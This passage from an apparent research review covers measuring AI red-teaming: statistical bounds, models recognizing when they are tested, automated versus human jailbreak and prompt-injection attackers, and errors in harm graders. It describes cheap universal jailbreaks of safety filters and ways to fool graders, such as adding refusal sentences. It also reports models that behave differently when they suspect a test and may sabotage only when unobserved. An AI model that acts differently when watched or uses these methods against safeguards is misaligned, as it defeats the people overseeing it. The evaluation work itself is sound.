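The calculation also requires independent attempts, which automated attackers often do not produce. If the 3,000 attempts consist of 60 ideas, each reworded 50 times, and the target's response depends only on the idea, the test has only 60 independent results and the bound rises to about 3/60, or 5%. An attacker whose training has narrowed its range of ideas could easily produce a run like this. Refinement also breaks independence, because each attempt builds on the one before. A developer can avoid this problem by counting each complete series of revisions as one attempt, which makes *n* much smaller.

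Even if the attempts were fully independent and the grader missed nothing, the 0.1% bound would apply only to the mix of attacks that this attacker generates. Perez and colleagues made this point in 2022, when they described a run without hits as evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases". If all 3,000 attempts were in English, they put no limit on the success rate in Portuguese. Another 30,000 attempts from the same attacker would tighten the bound to about 0.01% but still leave Portuguese untested. A determined person would also look for an attack that works and use it repeatedly, rather than pick attacks at random from this mix.

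### Targets that recognize a test

All of this assumes that the target behaves the same way in a test as in real use, but current models can often tell the two apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Many of the test transcripts were short questions and answers, which may be easier to spot than a careful audit.

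Models can recognize audits too. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, paired Petri audit transcripts with real conversations and asked each target model which looked more realistic. The targets chose the audit between 1% and 14% of the time, depending on the model, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. When the auditor drafted several versions of each step and revised them with criticism from a copy of the target, the range rose to 6–26%.

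Counting how often a model mentions that it might be in a test is a poor way to measure whether it can recognize one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two models, so a developer who tracked only mentions would have concluded that test awareness was declining.

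A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behavior, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its remarks about being tested. In some scenarios, the model then misbehaved more often. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that includes robot control, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not. But those episodes may have differed in other ways, and the benchmark showed no systematic effect on outcomes. Researchers in Anthropic's fellows program gave an auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Its audits then won 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%, but the rate at which the targets cheated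 on their tasks did not change significantly.

In the more realistic audits by Ahlqvist and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked worse and GPT-5.5 looked better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused when the harm was stated openly in the original audits, but it went along more often when the harm was part of routine work. GPT-5.5 improved because it had fewer occasions for drastic steps such as emailing a regulator unprompted. An artificial scenario can therefore hide misconduct or provoke it. The rule that one success proves a weakness still holds for a dangerous recipe, which is just as dangerous if the model wrote it during a test. It is less reliable when a model sabotages a fake project, because the model may only be playing along.

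More realistic simulations will not entirely stop models from recognizing tests. On ordinary coding tasks, the models that Souly and colleagues tested could barely distinguish the institute's simulations from real sessions, but they still recognized the sabotage scenarios as tests because of the task itself. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage but warned that a model might sabotage research only when it was very confident of not getting caught.

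*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes that developers narrow their safety claims when a model may behave differently in tests than in use. For the run of 3,000 failed attacks, developers would state the 0.1% bound as a limit on how often these attacks succeed under test conditions. If the target recognized the attacks as tests, running more of them would lower the bound without extending it to real use.

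## Automated attackers compared with human attackers

Whether an automated attacker is as good as human attackers depends on whether it is compared with a typical person, the best person or a whole group. Suppose 200 crime-fiction fans try to get the bookshop chatbot to name the murderer in each of the ten novels. Together they succeed with all ten, while the best single fan succeeds with eight and a typical fan with two. An attacker model that succeeds with six does much better than the typical fan, somewhat worse than the best fan and much worse than the group. Published studies have used all three comparisons, which is part of the reason they disagree.

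The share of targets broken is also only one measure, and an attacker can do well on one measure and poorly on another. Cost per success limits how often a developer can afford to repeat a test. Variety matters because fifty versions of one trick reveal only one weakness. Reach matters because someone who wants to build a weapon needs answers to many questions, so an attack that works on all of them is more dangerous than one that works on only one. A specialist may also recognize a harm that nobody else on the team would have thought to look for.

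### Share of targets broken

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) is the main evidence that people are better attackers than automated systems. The researchers tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including extra instructions to the model, training on known attacks, separate models that filter suspicious text, and checks hidden from attackers. Most of the defenses' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after testing against a fixed list of old attacks or a weak automated attacker. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%.

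The researchers ran an online competition in which more than 500 participants used prompt injection to try to make AI agents carry out a planted task. It had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. An automated search, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro kept rewriting earlier attempts, attempted 29 of the same scenarios, each a combination of a task, a target model and a defense. The search broke 69% of them. Together, the human participants broke all 29. Of the three people who attempted every scenario, the best broke 75%, and the other two broke fewer than the search did.

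The search and the best individual differ by about two scenarios. The gap between the search and the group is larger, but that comparison is less fair because up to several hundred people attempted each scenario while the search ran once. If every run had an independent 69% chance of breaking each scenario, two runs would break about 90% of them (1 − 0.31²) and three about 97%. The gain would be smaller if there were some scenarios the search could never break. Nasr and colleagues expect repeated runs to help considerably because results vary a lot from run to run.

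The participants were also at a disadvantage because they did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense, while the automated search received the filter's confidence score when it attacked a filter. The prizes also rewarded short attacks, so participants spent some effort shortening attacks that already worked. Nasr and colleagues concluded that human attackers were still often more successful, and that testers "cannot yet rely entirely on automated methods". This conclusion is fair for the participants' results as a group, but it depends on a developer being able to recruit many attackers.

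NIST, the US standards agency, also favors human competitions for measuring how defenses will hold up against real adversaries. It argues that people, unlike benchmarks, keep adapting. That is a reason to prefer people to a fixed list of attacks, but it does not show that they beat an automated attacker that also adapts.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) reported the opposite ranking six months before the competition results. The researchers analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a free platform with 30 challenges such as getting a chatbot to reveal a secret. Users who automated their attacks solved 69.5% of the challenges they attempted, compared with 47.6% for users who worked by hand. The researchers all work for Dreadnode, the security company that built Crucible, so they have a commercial interest in the case for automation.

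"Automated" here means that a human user ran a script. In more than half of the 347 automated cases, the same user also attacked the challenge by hand. The study therefore compares people who used scripts with people who did not, and the script users were probably more skilled and more determined. Persistence also affects the result because of how the study sorted sessions. Those with more than 1,000 requests counted as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so someone who gave up after three tries was counted as a manual failure. Automated sessions averaged about 472 attempts and manual sessions averaged eight.

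Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human ideas with automated execution, but users who combined manual work with scripts solved 63.1% of their challenges, compared with 76.9% for those who only ran scripts. The mixed group may have turned to scripts after failing by hand, which would mean their challenges were harder. Either way, the data support giving human testers better tools but are only weak evidence for replacing them.

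In 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a much stronger trained attacker, which it had tested on scenarios from a prompt-injection competition. In the original competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000 (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). OpenAI (2026) reports in its announcement that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios on OpenAI's own copy of the competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers. In their paper on GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues found that even GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, roughly matched the human figure with a single attack and no chance to query the target first.

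The GPT-Red paper calls the 13% an average attack success rate, so it probably describes how often the typical human-written attack in the dataset succeeded. Competitors had aimed many of those attacks at other models. The 13% is unlikely to be the share of scenarios that the competitors broke as a group, because in the original competition they found at least one successful attack in 35% or more of the scenarios for every model, including Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant. GPT-Red has beaten the typical human attacker by a wide margin. It may also have beaten the competitors as a group, but the 13% figure cannot establish that.

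The two sides also had unequal resources. GPT-Red had trained against earlier OpenAI models and could refine each attack against the target before submitting it. The competitors could also test attacks before submitting them, but they saw the models under random false names and decided for themselves where to spend their time. Wallace and colleagues add in a footnote that the result does not mean GPT-Red is universally better, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses.

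OpenAI and Anthropic have both kept people in their testing. OpenAI plans to use GPT-Red alongside human and outside red-teamers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's safeguards against jailbreaks, relied on human red-teamers to analyze how robust the safeguards were.

The 2025 ranking of human attackers above automated ones no longer holds as a general rule for prompt injection. The automated search that broke 69% of the scenarios used a general-purpose model, while GPT-Red, a specially trained attacker, now produces attacks far stronger than the average human attack. The two studies do not show whether GPT-Red would beat 500 people on the same targets, because they used different scenarios and human baselines.

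OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which complicates any later comparison between automated and human attackers. On the copied competition, GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 fell below 4%, and the old human attacks all failed. But those human attacks were by then a fixed list, and tests of that kind had made the 12 defenses look strong in 2025. People who could adapt their attacks to GPT-5.6 might do better. GPT-Red's low success rate is also weaker evidence than it would be for another model, because GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

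### Time and money per success

People tend to need fewer attempts than automated attackers. In the 2025 competition, the best participant needed as few as 50 queries. The automated search had up to 800 per scenario to reach its 69%, although it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. Counting queries favors people, however, because a person may need minutes to write an attack that a model writes in seconds.

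Comparing times can also favor people. On Crucible, the median successful manual user took 1.5 minutes and the median automated user took 11.6. Mulla and colleagues report a 5.2-fold difference, although these medians imply a nearly eightfold one. They warn that the comparison is biased because people solve the easy challenges by hand before writing a script.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) reports the cost of automated attacks, mainly on Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that Anthropic uses to block dangerous exchanges. People had spent more than 3,700 hours attacking this system and had found only one fully successful attack. The institute's automated method found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful questions, using about 660,000 queries at a cost of about $330. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met the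 standard in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. A similar run against the input filter for OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about $210.

These prices exclude most of the work. The institute spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The automated part defeated only the filter, so the institute added a basic jailbreak that a person had found to get past the model's own refusals.

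An example with invented rates illustrates the effect of development costs. Suppose an hour of skilled work costs $100 and the automated method took 1,000 hours to develop. The human campaign's one success then cost $370,000, and the first automated success cost $100,330. If the same method broke nine more systems without further development, the average cost per success would fall to $10,330. But if each new system required a month of adaptation, at 160 hours, each would cost another $16,000, nearly 50 times the $330 price of the run. Automation therefore saves most when a developer repeats much the same test, for instance on each new version of a model, and may save little on a one-off test of an unfamiliar system.

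The low price is also more realistic for a provider than for a criminal. The institute used accounts that were exempt from bans, whereas OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary account that triggered its filter so often. A provider testing its own model can exempt its own accounts.

### Variety and reach

Some human attacks work across many scenarios and models, but few people find them. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, the most versatile attack worked, with small changes of wording, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. One participant wrote all 63 successful versions. The top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the results of a competition depend heavily on whether a few very good attackers take part, and a developer that hires ten testers may not get any of them.

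Attack success rates also understate the value of attacks that beat a difficult target, because they count every success equally. The attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against the other models. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an easier target, worked on Opus 4.5.

Automated attacks can work on a wide range of questions too. The jailbreak that UK AISI found raised the average score for harmful detail from 0% to 25.5% on biological misuse questions that the method had not used while searching, and to 68% once the researchers added basic prompting strategies. Tailored attacks such as GPT-Red's help show how weak a particular model is, while a universal jailbreak gives a better idea of how much harm could follow if one attack became public.

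Earlier automated attackers did poorly on variety. OpenAI wrote in a post on red-teaming with people and AI that these attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that did not work. Nasr and colleagues likewise noticed no completely new strategy among the results of their search.

OpenAI's trained attackers seem to have improved on this. OpenAI reported that the one it built to test its Atlas browser could discover new and realistic attacks, and an early version of GPT-Red found a class of attack that its developers considered new. Another research group discovered that class independently at about the same time. Human competitors used much the same approach, and it had the highest success rate of the strategies Dziemian and colleagues identified. For prompt injection, an automated attacker has therefore found one of the best tactics that people know. This falls well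 short of showing that automated attacks are as varied as human ones. None of these studies counted the distinct weaknesses that people and automated attackers found in the same targets, which a proper comparison would require.

### Harms that only a specialist would look for

An automated attacker that works toward an assigned goal can miss a harm that nobody listed. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) reports that red-teaming of GPT-4o's speech feature revealed that the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. An attacker model looking for dangerous advice, paired with a grader that read only transcripts, would have missed this. A virologist might also notice that an innocent-looking answer solves the one step that usually stops amateurs.

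The head-to-head studies do not test this kind of recognition. Most used volunteers from a competition or a public platform and scored success in ways that required little knowledge of the subject.

| Comparison | People | How success was decided |
|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | More than 500 entrants in an open competition, from beginners to experts | Software checked whether the agent had carried out the planted task; human judges heard appeals |
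| Mulla and colleagues | 1,674 users of a free platform | The user obtained a hidden code, which the platform verified |
| Dziemian and colleagues, whose scenarios OpenAI reused for GPT-Red | 464 entrants with varying experience | Software checked the agent's actions; in most scenarios, an AI grader also checked whether the reply concealed the attack |
| UK AISI | Human red-teamers who had spent more than 3,700 hours on the same safeguards | A rubric checked answers for specific technical details |

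In the competitions and on Crucible, software could mostly determine whether an attack succeeded, for example by checking whether an agent sent the planted email. This makes comparisons easy to run, which probably helps explain why so many of them concern prompt injection. Some of the entrants were presumably experienced at attacking AI systems, so for prompt injection the studies come fairly close to comparing automated attackers with human experts.

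UK AISI used questions about biological misuse, but a rubric that looks for technical details can pass an answer that would fail in a laboratory. People who label jailbreaks by hand may also miss such errors. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares different models' safeguards, the team labeled 600 jailbreak attempts on subjects that included biology, chemistry and explosives. The labelers knew red-teaming but were not experts in those subjects. They required a technical answer to be specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess its accuracy, but did not have to judge the accuracy themselves.

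None of these studies compared domain experts, such as virologists or chemists, with an attacker model on the same target. A good comparison would give both sides the same goals and instructions, so that differences in the results could not come from differences in the task. Both sides would also have the same spending limit, because equal hours would favor the model and equal queries would favor the experts. Other experts would then judge whether the answers would work, without knowing which side had obtained them.

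Such a study could include a third group of experts who use the attacker model, to test whether the combination finds more than either does alone. It should also give the experts some time without assigned goals, so they can follow their own suspicions. The most useful result might be a list of the dangerous answers that only the experts thought to ask for.

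## How grader errors change a reported success rate

Developers usually rely on a grader to score free-text answers, because software can check whether an agent sent a planted email but not whether an answer about explosives would help anyone. The choice of grader can greatly change the result. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana used three general-purpose models as graders for I-GCG, a jailbreak method that adds an optimized string of characters to a request. With the same grading instructions, the attack success rate ranged from 6% to 88% depending on which model graded the answers.

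### Kinds of grader

Early jailbreak papers often counted any response that didn't open with a stock refusal phrase as a success, without using an AI grader. Davis and colleagues give an example of the errors this causes. A model was asked for an advertisement urging children to eat laundry detergent, and it warned parents about the danger instead. The method counted the warning as a successful attack because it didn't open with a stock refusal phrase.

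A fine-tuned classifier is a model trained on labeled examples solely to score responses. The best known comes from *HarmBench* (2024), a red-teaming benchmark whose developers trained an open Meta model on judgments from GPT-4. The classifier reads a description of a harmful behavior and a response, then answers yes or no. Its instructions, reproduced in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), tell it not to count vague or very short instances, or text that only discusses the behavior.

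A developer can also ask a general model a yes/no question. This is cheap and needs no training, but the verdicts depend on both the model and the wording of the question.

Rubric scorers break the judgment into parts. StrongREJECT, one of six graders that Mu (2026) compared in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, scores refusals as zero. It rates other responses for how convincing and specific they are, and combines the ratings into a score between 0 and 1. JADES divides the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each one. The developer has to pick a cutoff to turn such scores into a success rate. A lower cutoff catches more harmful responses but also flags more harmless ones.

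Mu ran the six graders on two sets of human-labeled responses, using the same underlying model for the five that needed one. JADES agreed best with the human labels and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the harmless responses in one set and 3.9% in the other. StrongREJECT came second, with the HarmBench classifier close behind, and graders that relied mainly on a single overall verdict did noticeably worse. Splitting the judgment into parts seems to help, although JADES's developers built one of the two datasets.

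In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees two responses and picks the more harmful one. *PatchBench* (2026) used at least 50 such comparisons per response to compute Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, and people then reviewed the top 200 responses from each model. This method is good for finding a model's worst failures, but it can't produce a success rate, because the grader must pick one response even when both are harmless. Graders that compare responses well also may not score them well. In *RankJudge* (2026), graders ranked somewhat differently when they compared two conversations than when they scored each one separately.

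### Precision, recall and specificity

In the bookshop example, the grader flagged 30 of 200 responses as spoilers, but the chatbot had named the wrong killer in 10 of them. Suppose someone who knows the novels reads all 200 responses and finds five real spoilers that the grader missed.

| | Real spoiler | Not a spoiler | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flagged it | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Grader cleared it | 5 | 165 | 170 |
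| Total | 25 | 175 | 200 |

Precision, the share of flagged responses that are spoilers, is 20 out of 30, or 67%. Recall, the share of spoilers that the grader caught, is 20 out of 25, or 80%. Specificity, the share of harmless responses that it cleared, is 165 out of 175, or 94%. The reported rate is 15% and the true rate is 12.5%, because the 5 missed spoilers offset only half of the 10 false flags.

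Precision depends on how many of the responses were spoilers because it combines both columns of the table, whereas recall and specificity each use a single column and so don't. If a better-protected chatbot gave only 5 real spoilers in 200 responses, the same grader would flag about 4 of them along with about 11 harmless responses, and its precision would drop from 67% to about 26%.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can also mislead. In one of Mu's datasets, people had labeled only 73 of the 330 responses as successful jailbreaks. A grader that marked every response as harmless would have been 78% accurate. The grader from JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate, yet more than a third of the responses it flagged were harmless.

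### Gao's test of four graders

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four graders on 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set. Three people had labeled each response, and Gao treated the majority label as correct. One grader was the HarmBench classifier. The other three were small open models, Phi-3.5-mini and two sizes of Qwen2.5, which answered a short yes/no question.

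Gao reports precision, recall and accuracy but not specificity, which has to be calculated. If *h* responses are harmful, the classifier misses 0.026*h* of them, because its recall is 0.974, and wrongly flags about 0.192*h* harmless ones, because its precision is 0.835. It got about 59 responses wrong in total, so *h* is about 270, which leaves about 326 harmless responses. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these counts.

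| Grader | Precision | Recall | Specificity (implied) | Reported success rate (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 0.84 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 0.87 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.99 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.99 | 3% |

The true success rate was 45%, according to the human labels. The classifier caught nearly all of the harmful responses but also flagged about one in six harmless ones. The two Qwen models rarely flagged harmless responses, mostly because they rarely flagged anything. Phi-3.5-mini flagged fewer harmless responses than the classifier, but its precision was still lower because it caught far fewer harmful ones.

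Gao then took harmful responses that each grader had correctly flagged and added innocuous text around them, without changing the harmful passage. The additions were a refusal sentence at the start, friendly small talk, an educational framing and a fictional framing. At least one of them flipped the verdict in 57% of cases for Phi-3.5-mini, 83% for Qwen2.5-7B and 100% for Qwen2.5-3B, but only 3.4% for the classifier. Two people checked 80 of the flipped responses and found that all 80 still contained the harmful content.

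The refusal sentence alone flipped between 39% and 88% of the small models' verdicts. Qwen2.5-7B caught 47 of the 270 harmful responses without a refusal sentence in front, but only 8 of those 47 with one. This could affect ordinary tests too, since target models sometimes open with a refusal and then answer anyway. The classifier has a different weakness. Gao used its published weights to search for character strings that would flip its verdicts, and succeeded in 21 of 30 cases.

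These results come from a single dataset and from models far weaker than today's best. Gao did not tune the yes/no question, so better wording might have raised recall, and two of the flip rates are based on only 16 and 47 responses. The study is therefore weak evidence of how well a leading model would grade, but its figures are still useful for showing how given error rates change a reported result.

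### A 5% success rate under three graders

Suppose a provider will release a model only if fewer than 10% of attacks succeed, and the true rate is 5%. Out of 10,000 responses, 500 are harmful and 9,500 are harmless. With Gao's error rates, the classifier catches 487 of the harmful responses and wrongly flags about 1,515 of the harmless ones, for a reported success rate of 20%. Phi-3.5-mini catches 324 and wrongly flags about 1,195, for a reported rate of 15%. Qwen2.5-7B catches 87 and wrongly flags about 87, for a reported rate of 1.7%. The model fails with the first two graders and passes with the third.

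Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general equation:

reported rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Even if a model never gave a harmful response, the reported attack success rate would be 16% with the classifier and 13% with Phi-3.5-mini, so no model could meet the 10% limit with either grader. With Qwen2.5-7B, a model would pass with a true rate as high as about 55%, so whether a model met the limit would depend mostly on which grader the provider chose.

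In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that a grader overstates rates below a certain crossover point and understates those above it. For Phi-3.5-mini the crossover is about 26%, so it reports 15% when the true rate is 5%, but reported 36% on Gao's responses, where the true rate was 45%.

Success rates for different models may not be comparable even when the same grader scores them all. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the grader is 80% accurate on each. It reports 60% for the first model and 46% for the second, because it makes more false alarms than misses on the first model's responses and more misses than false alarms on the second's.

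False alarms matter even more when a developer counts goals instead of attempts. Suppose an attacker tries each goal 20 times, and a goal counts as achieved if the grader flags any of the 20 responses. If the chatbot never reveals an ending and the grader's errors are independent, a specificity of 0.84 would make about 97% of the goals look achieved (1 − 0.84²⁰). Even a specificity of 0.99 would make about 18% look achieved. Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a grader that misreads one response will often misread similar ones, but the effect could still be large.

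### Correcting the reported rate

A developer who knows the grader's recall and specificity can solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening tests, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for AI graders. The numerator is the reported rate minus the rate the grader would report if every response were harmless. The denominator is the rate it would report if every response were harmful minus that same all-harmless rate. For the classifier, this gives (0.200 + 0.840 − 1) / (0.974 + 0.840 − 1) = 0.040 / 0.814, or about 5%. The formula also recovers 5% from Phi-3.5-mini's reported 15% and Qwen2.5-7B's 1.7%.

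For graders that flag too much, Gao recommends a simpler correction: multiplying the reported rate by the grader's precision. This works on Gao's own data, where 53% × 0.835 gives 44%, close to the true rate of 45%. But if the true rate is 5%, the grader reports 20%, and the correction gives about 17%, more than three times too high. The precision of 0.835 comes from a dataset in which almost half of the responses were harmful. When only 5% are harmful, 487 of the 2,002 responses the grader flags are harmful, a precision of 24%.

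Multiplying by 24% would give 4.9%, which is slightly too low only because the classifier misses a few harmful responses. To get the 24%, the developer would need people to check a sample of the flagged responses from the new test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also multiplies success rates by precision, which correctly removes false alarms if the precision was measured on the same mix of responses. It doesn't correct for harmful responses that the grader misses, which are the main problem with the Qwen models.

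### Whether the error rates carry over

The full correction allows the share of harmful responses to differ between the labeled data and the new test, but it assumes that the grader catches the same share of harmful responses and clears the same share of harmless ones in both. That assumption often fails with new attacks or specialist subjects. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing one model's error rates for another can make the worse model look better.

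Correcting for grader error sometimes gives a success rate below zero, which means the assumed error rates are incompatible with the reported rate (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026, *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*). For example, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, checked their grader against 859 human-labeled responses. It wrongly flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones and missed 16.4% of the harmful ones. With those error rates, the reported rate should be at least 37.9% for any model, but the benchmark's average under attack was 18.65%. The correction turns this into −42%.

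The grader must therefore have raised false alarms less often in the benchmark than on the labeled responses, perhaps because the benchmark contained more plain refusals. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise, and they base most of their grades on a comparison with a reference system, which removes some of the shared error. But their top grade requires a reported rate of at most 0.1%. Even a perfectly safe model would probably miss that grade if the grader wrongly flagged more than one harmless response in a thousand.

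A plausible result doesn't prove that the error rates carried over, so the safest approach is to label responses from the new test. Nine countries and the EU recommend validating automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample, in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance excludes red-teaming, but its reasoning applies there at least as strongly because attacks produce unusual responses. Where errors vary in a known way, a developer can also model the variation. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical method from the UK AI Security Institute that estimates how a grader's differences from human graders depend on features such as response length or the model that wrote the response.

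### Uncertainty from the human labels

Even when the error rates carry over, the developer has only estimates of them. The classifier's specificity of 0.84 was estimated from 326 harmless responses, so its standard error is about two percentage points. A reported rate of 20% would correspond to a true rate of about 7% if the real specificity were 0.86, but about 2.5% if it were 0.82.

Lee and colleagues combine all the sources of sampling error in one formula. For *n* graded responses, *m*₀ harmless and *m*₁ harmful labeled responses, reported rate *p*, corrected rate *θ*, recall *r* and specificity *s*, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

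[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁] / (*r* + *s* − 1)²

Running more attacks shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on the number of human labels, and at a true rate of 5%, nearly all of the label error comes from specificity. With Gao's 596 labels and an unlimited number of graded responses, the 95% interval around the classifier's corrected 5% would still run from about 0.4% to 9.6%, so the provider could barely say that the model met the 10% limit.

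The correction is also less stable for a weak grader because it divides by recall plus specificity minus 1. This denominator is 0.81 for the classifier but only 0.16 for Qwen2.5-7B, so small errors in Qwen2.5-7B's estimated recall and specificity have large effects on the corrected rate. Fiedler also warns about this instability. Qwen2.5-7B's specificity estimate is based on only three false alarms in the validation set. With one false alarm, the corrected rate would be about 8% instead of 5%, and with five it would be about 1%.

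A developer who corrects a success rate for grader errors should also report an interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows one way to do this, in a study where GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. The model correctly classified 61 of the 70 pairs labeled similar and 91 of the 94 labeled dissimilar. The researchers recalculated the corrected rate 10,000 times, each time resampling the papers and redrawing the two error rates from their plausible ranges, and reported the middle 95% of the results.

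Missed harm also weakens the conclusion from a run with no recorded successes. If a grader marks 3,000 independent attempts as unsuccessful, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 0.1%, assuming the grader misses nothing. With Qwen2.5-7B's recall of 17%, the bound rises to about 0.6%. It would be about 3.4% if the target opened its harmful answers with a refusal and recall fell to the 3% that Gao's flips suggest. A developer who hasn't measured recall can't calculate a bound. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about graders that report no failures.

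## How well graders agree with people on adversarial and expert material

A grader's error rates often change when attacks push the target model into unusual responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a March 2026 study, compared four graders with human labels on such responses and found that the graders did little better than guessing. Other researchers have found that graders agree with people almost as often as people agree with each other. Much of the difference between these findings comes from how many of the responses were easy to judge.

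### Four graders and 6,642 human labels

The researchers used five attacks to try 100 of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench's test set on four open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

| Attack | How it works | Role of a grader in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Sends the request unchanged, many times | None |
| GCG | Adds a string of characters that makes the target more likely to begin by agreeing | None |
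| GCG-REINFORCE | Adds a string in the same way, but searches for one that raises a grader's score | Guides the search |
| Best-of-N | Makes small random changes to the characters of the request, up to 10,000 times | Picks the most harmful response |
| PAIR | An attacker model rewrites the request after each reply | Unclear: one passage describes feedback from a grader, another rules it out |

A fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT first scored every response, and people labeled only those that scored above 0.5. The researchers labeled 2,370 responses themselves, and labelers hired through the company Labelbox labeled another 4,272 after passing a ten-question quiz. The scale ran from 1 (plain refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and anything rated 3 (partial compliance) or higher counted as harmful. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labelers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

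They then compared the labels with the verdicts of four other graders (the HarmBench classifier, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3). The main comparison used 2,746 responses. Half of the responses for each pairing of attack and target were harmful, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. On responses to direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma-27B. It was right about 90% of the time in Gao's test. The researchers give the average accuracy of all four graders as 57% in one place and 53% in another. A different cutoff would not have helped much, at least for JailJudge. Its AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

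Some of the study's other figures conflict too. It mentions 6,442 labels in one passage, but the two batches add up to 6,642. It also reports 1,437 harmful responses and 5,205 harmless ones, but gives the shares as 78% harmful and 22% harmless. The percentages are probably reversed, because the researchers write that the number of responses fell as the score rose from 1 to 5, so the top three levels could hold at most 60% of the responses. If the counts are right, people disagreed with StrongREJECT on nearly four out of five of the responses it had flagged.

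### How attacks collect a grader's mistakes

False alarms add up over repeated attempts, so an attack that samples thousands of responses can look successful even with a very accurate grader. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless responses. A single false flag is enough for the developer to record a successful attack, even if the target never gave a harmful answer. In one of the study's examples, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the grader's precision.

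GCG-REINFORCE optimizes attack strings directly against a grader. A string earns the same reward whether it extracts real help or a response the grader wrongly scores as harmful, so the search settles on whichever is easier to find. Consistent with this, JailJudge's AUROC was lowest on GCG-REINFORCE responses and highest on plain GCG responses, although this result covers only one grader and one target. Human ratings of harm also did not rise as the attacks progressed, but this is harder to interpret because StrongREJECT had already filtered out most of the refusals that would have lowered the early ratings.

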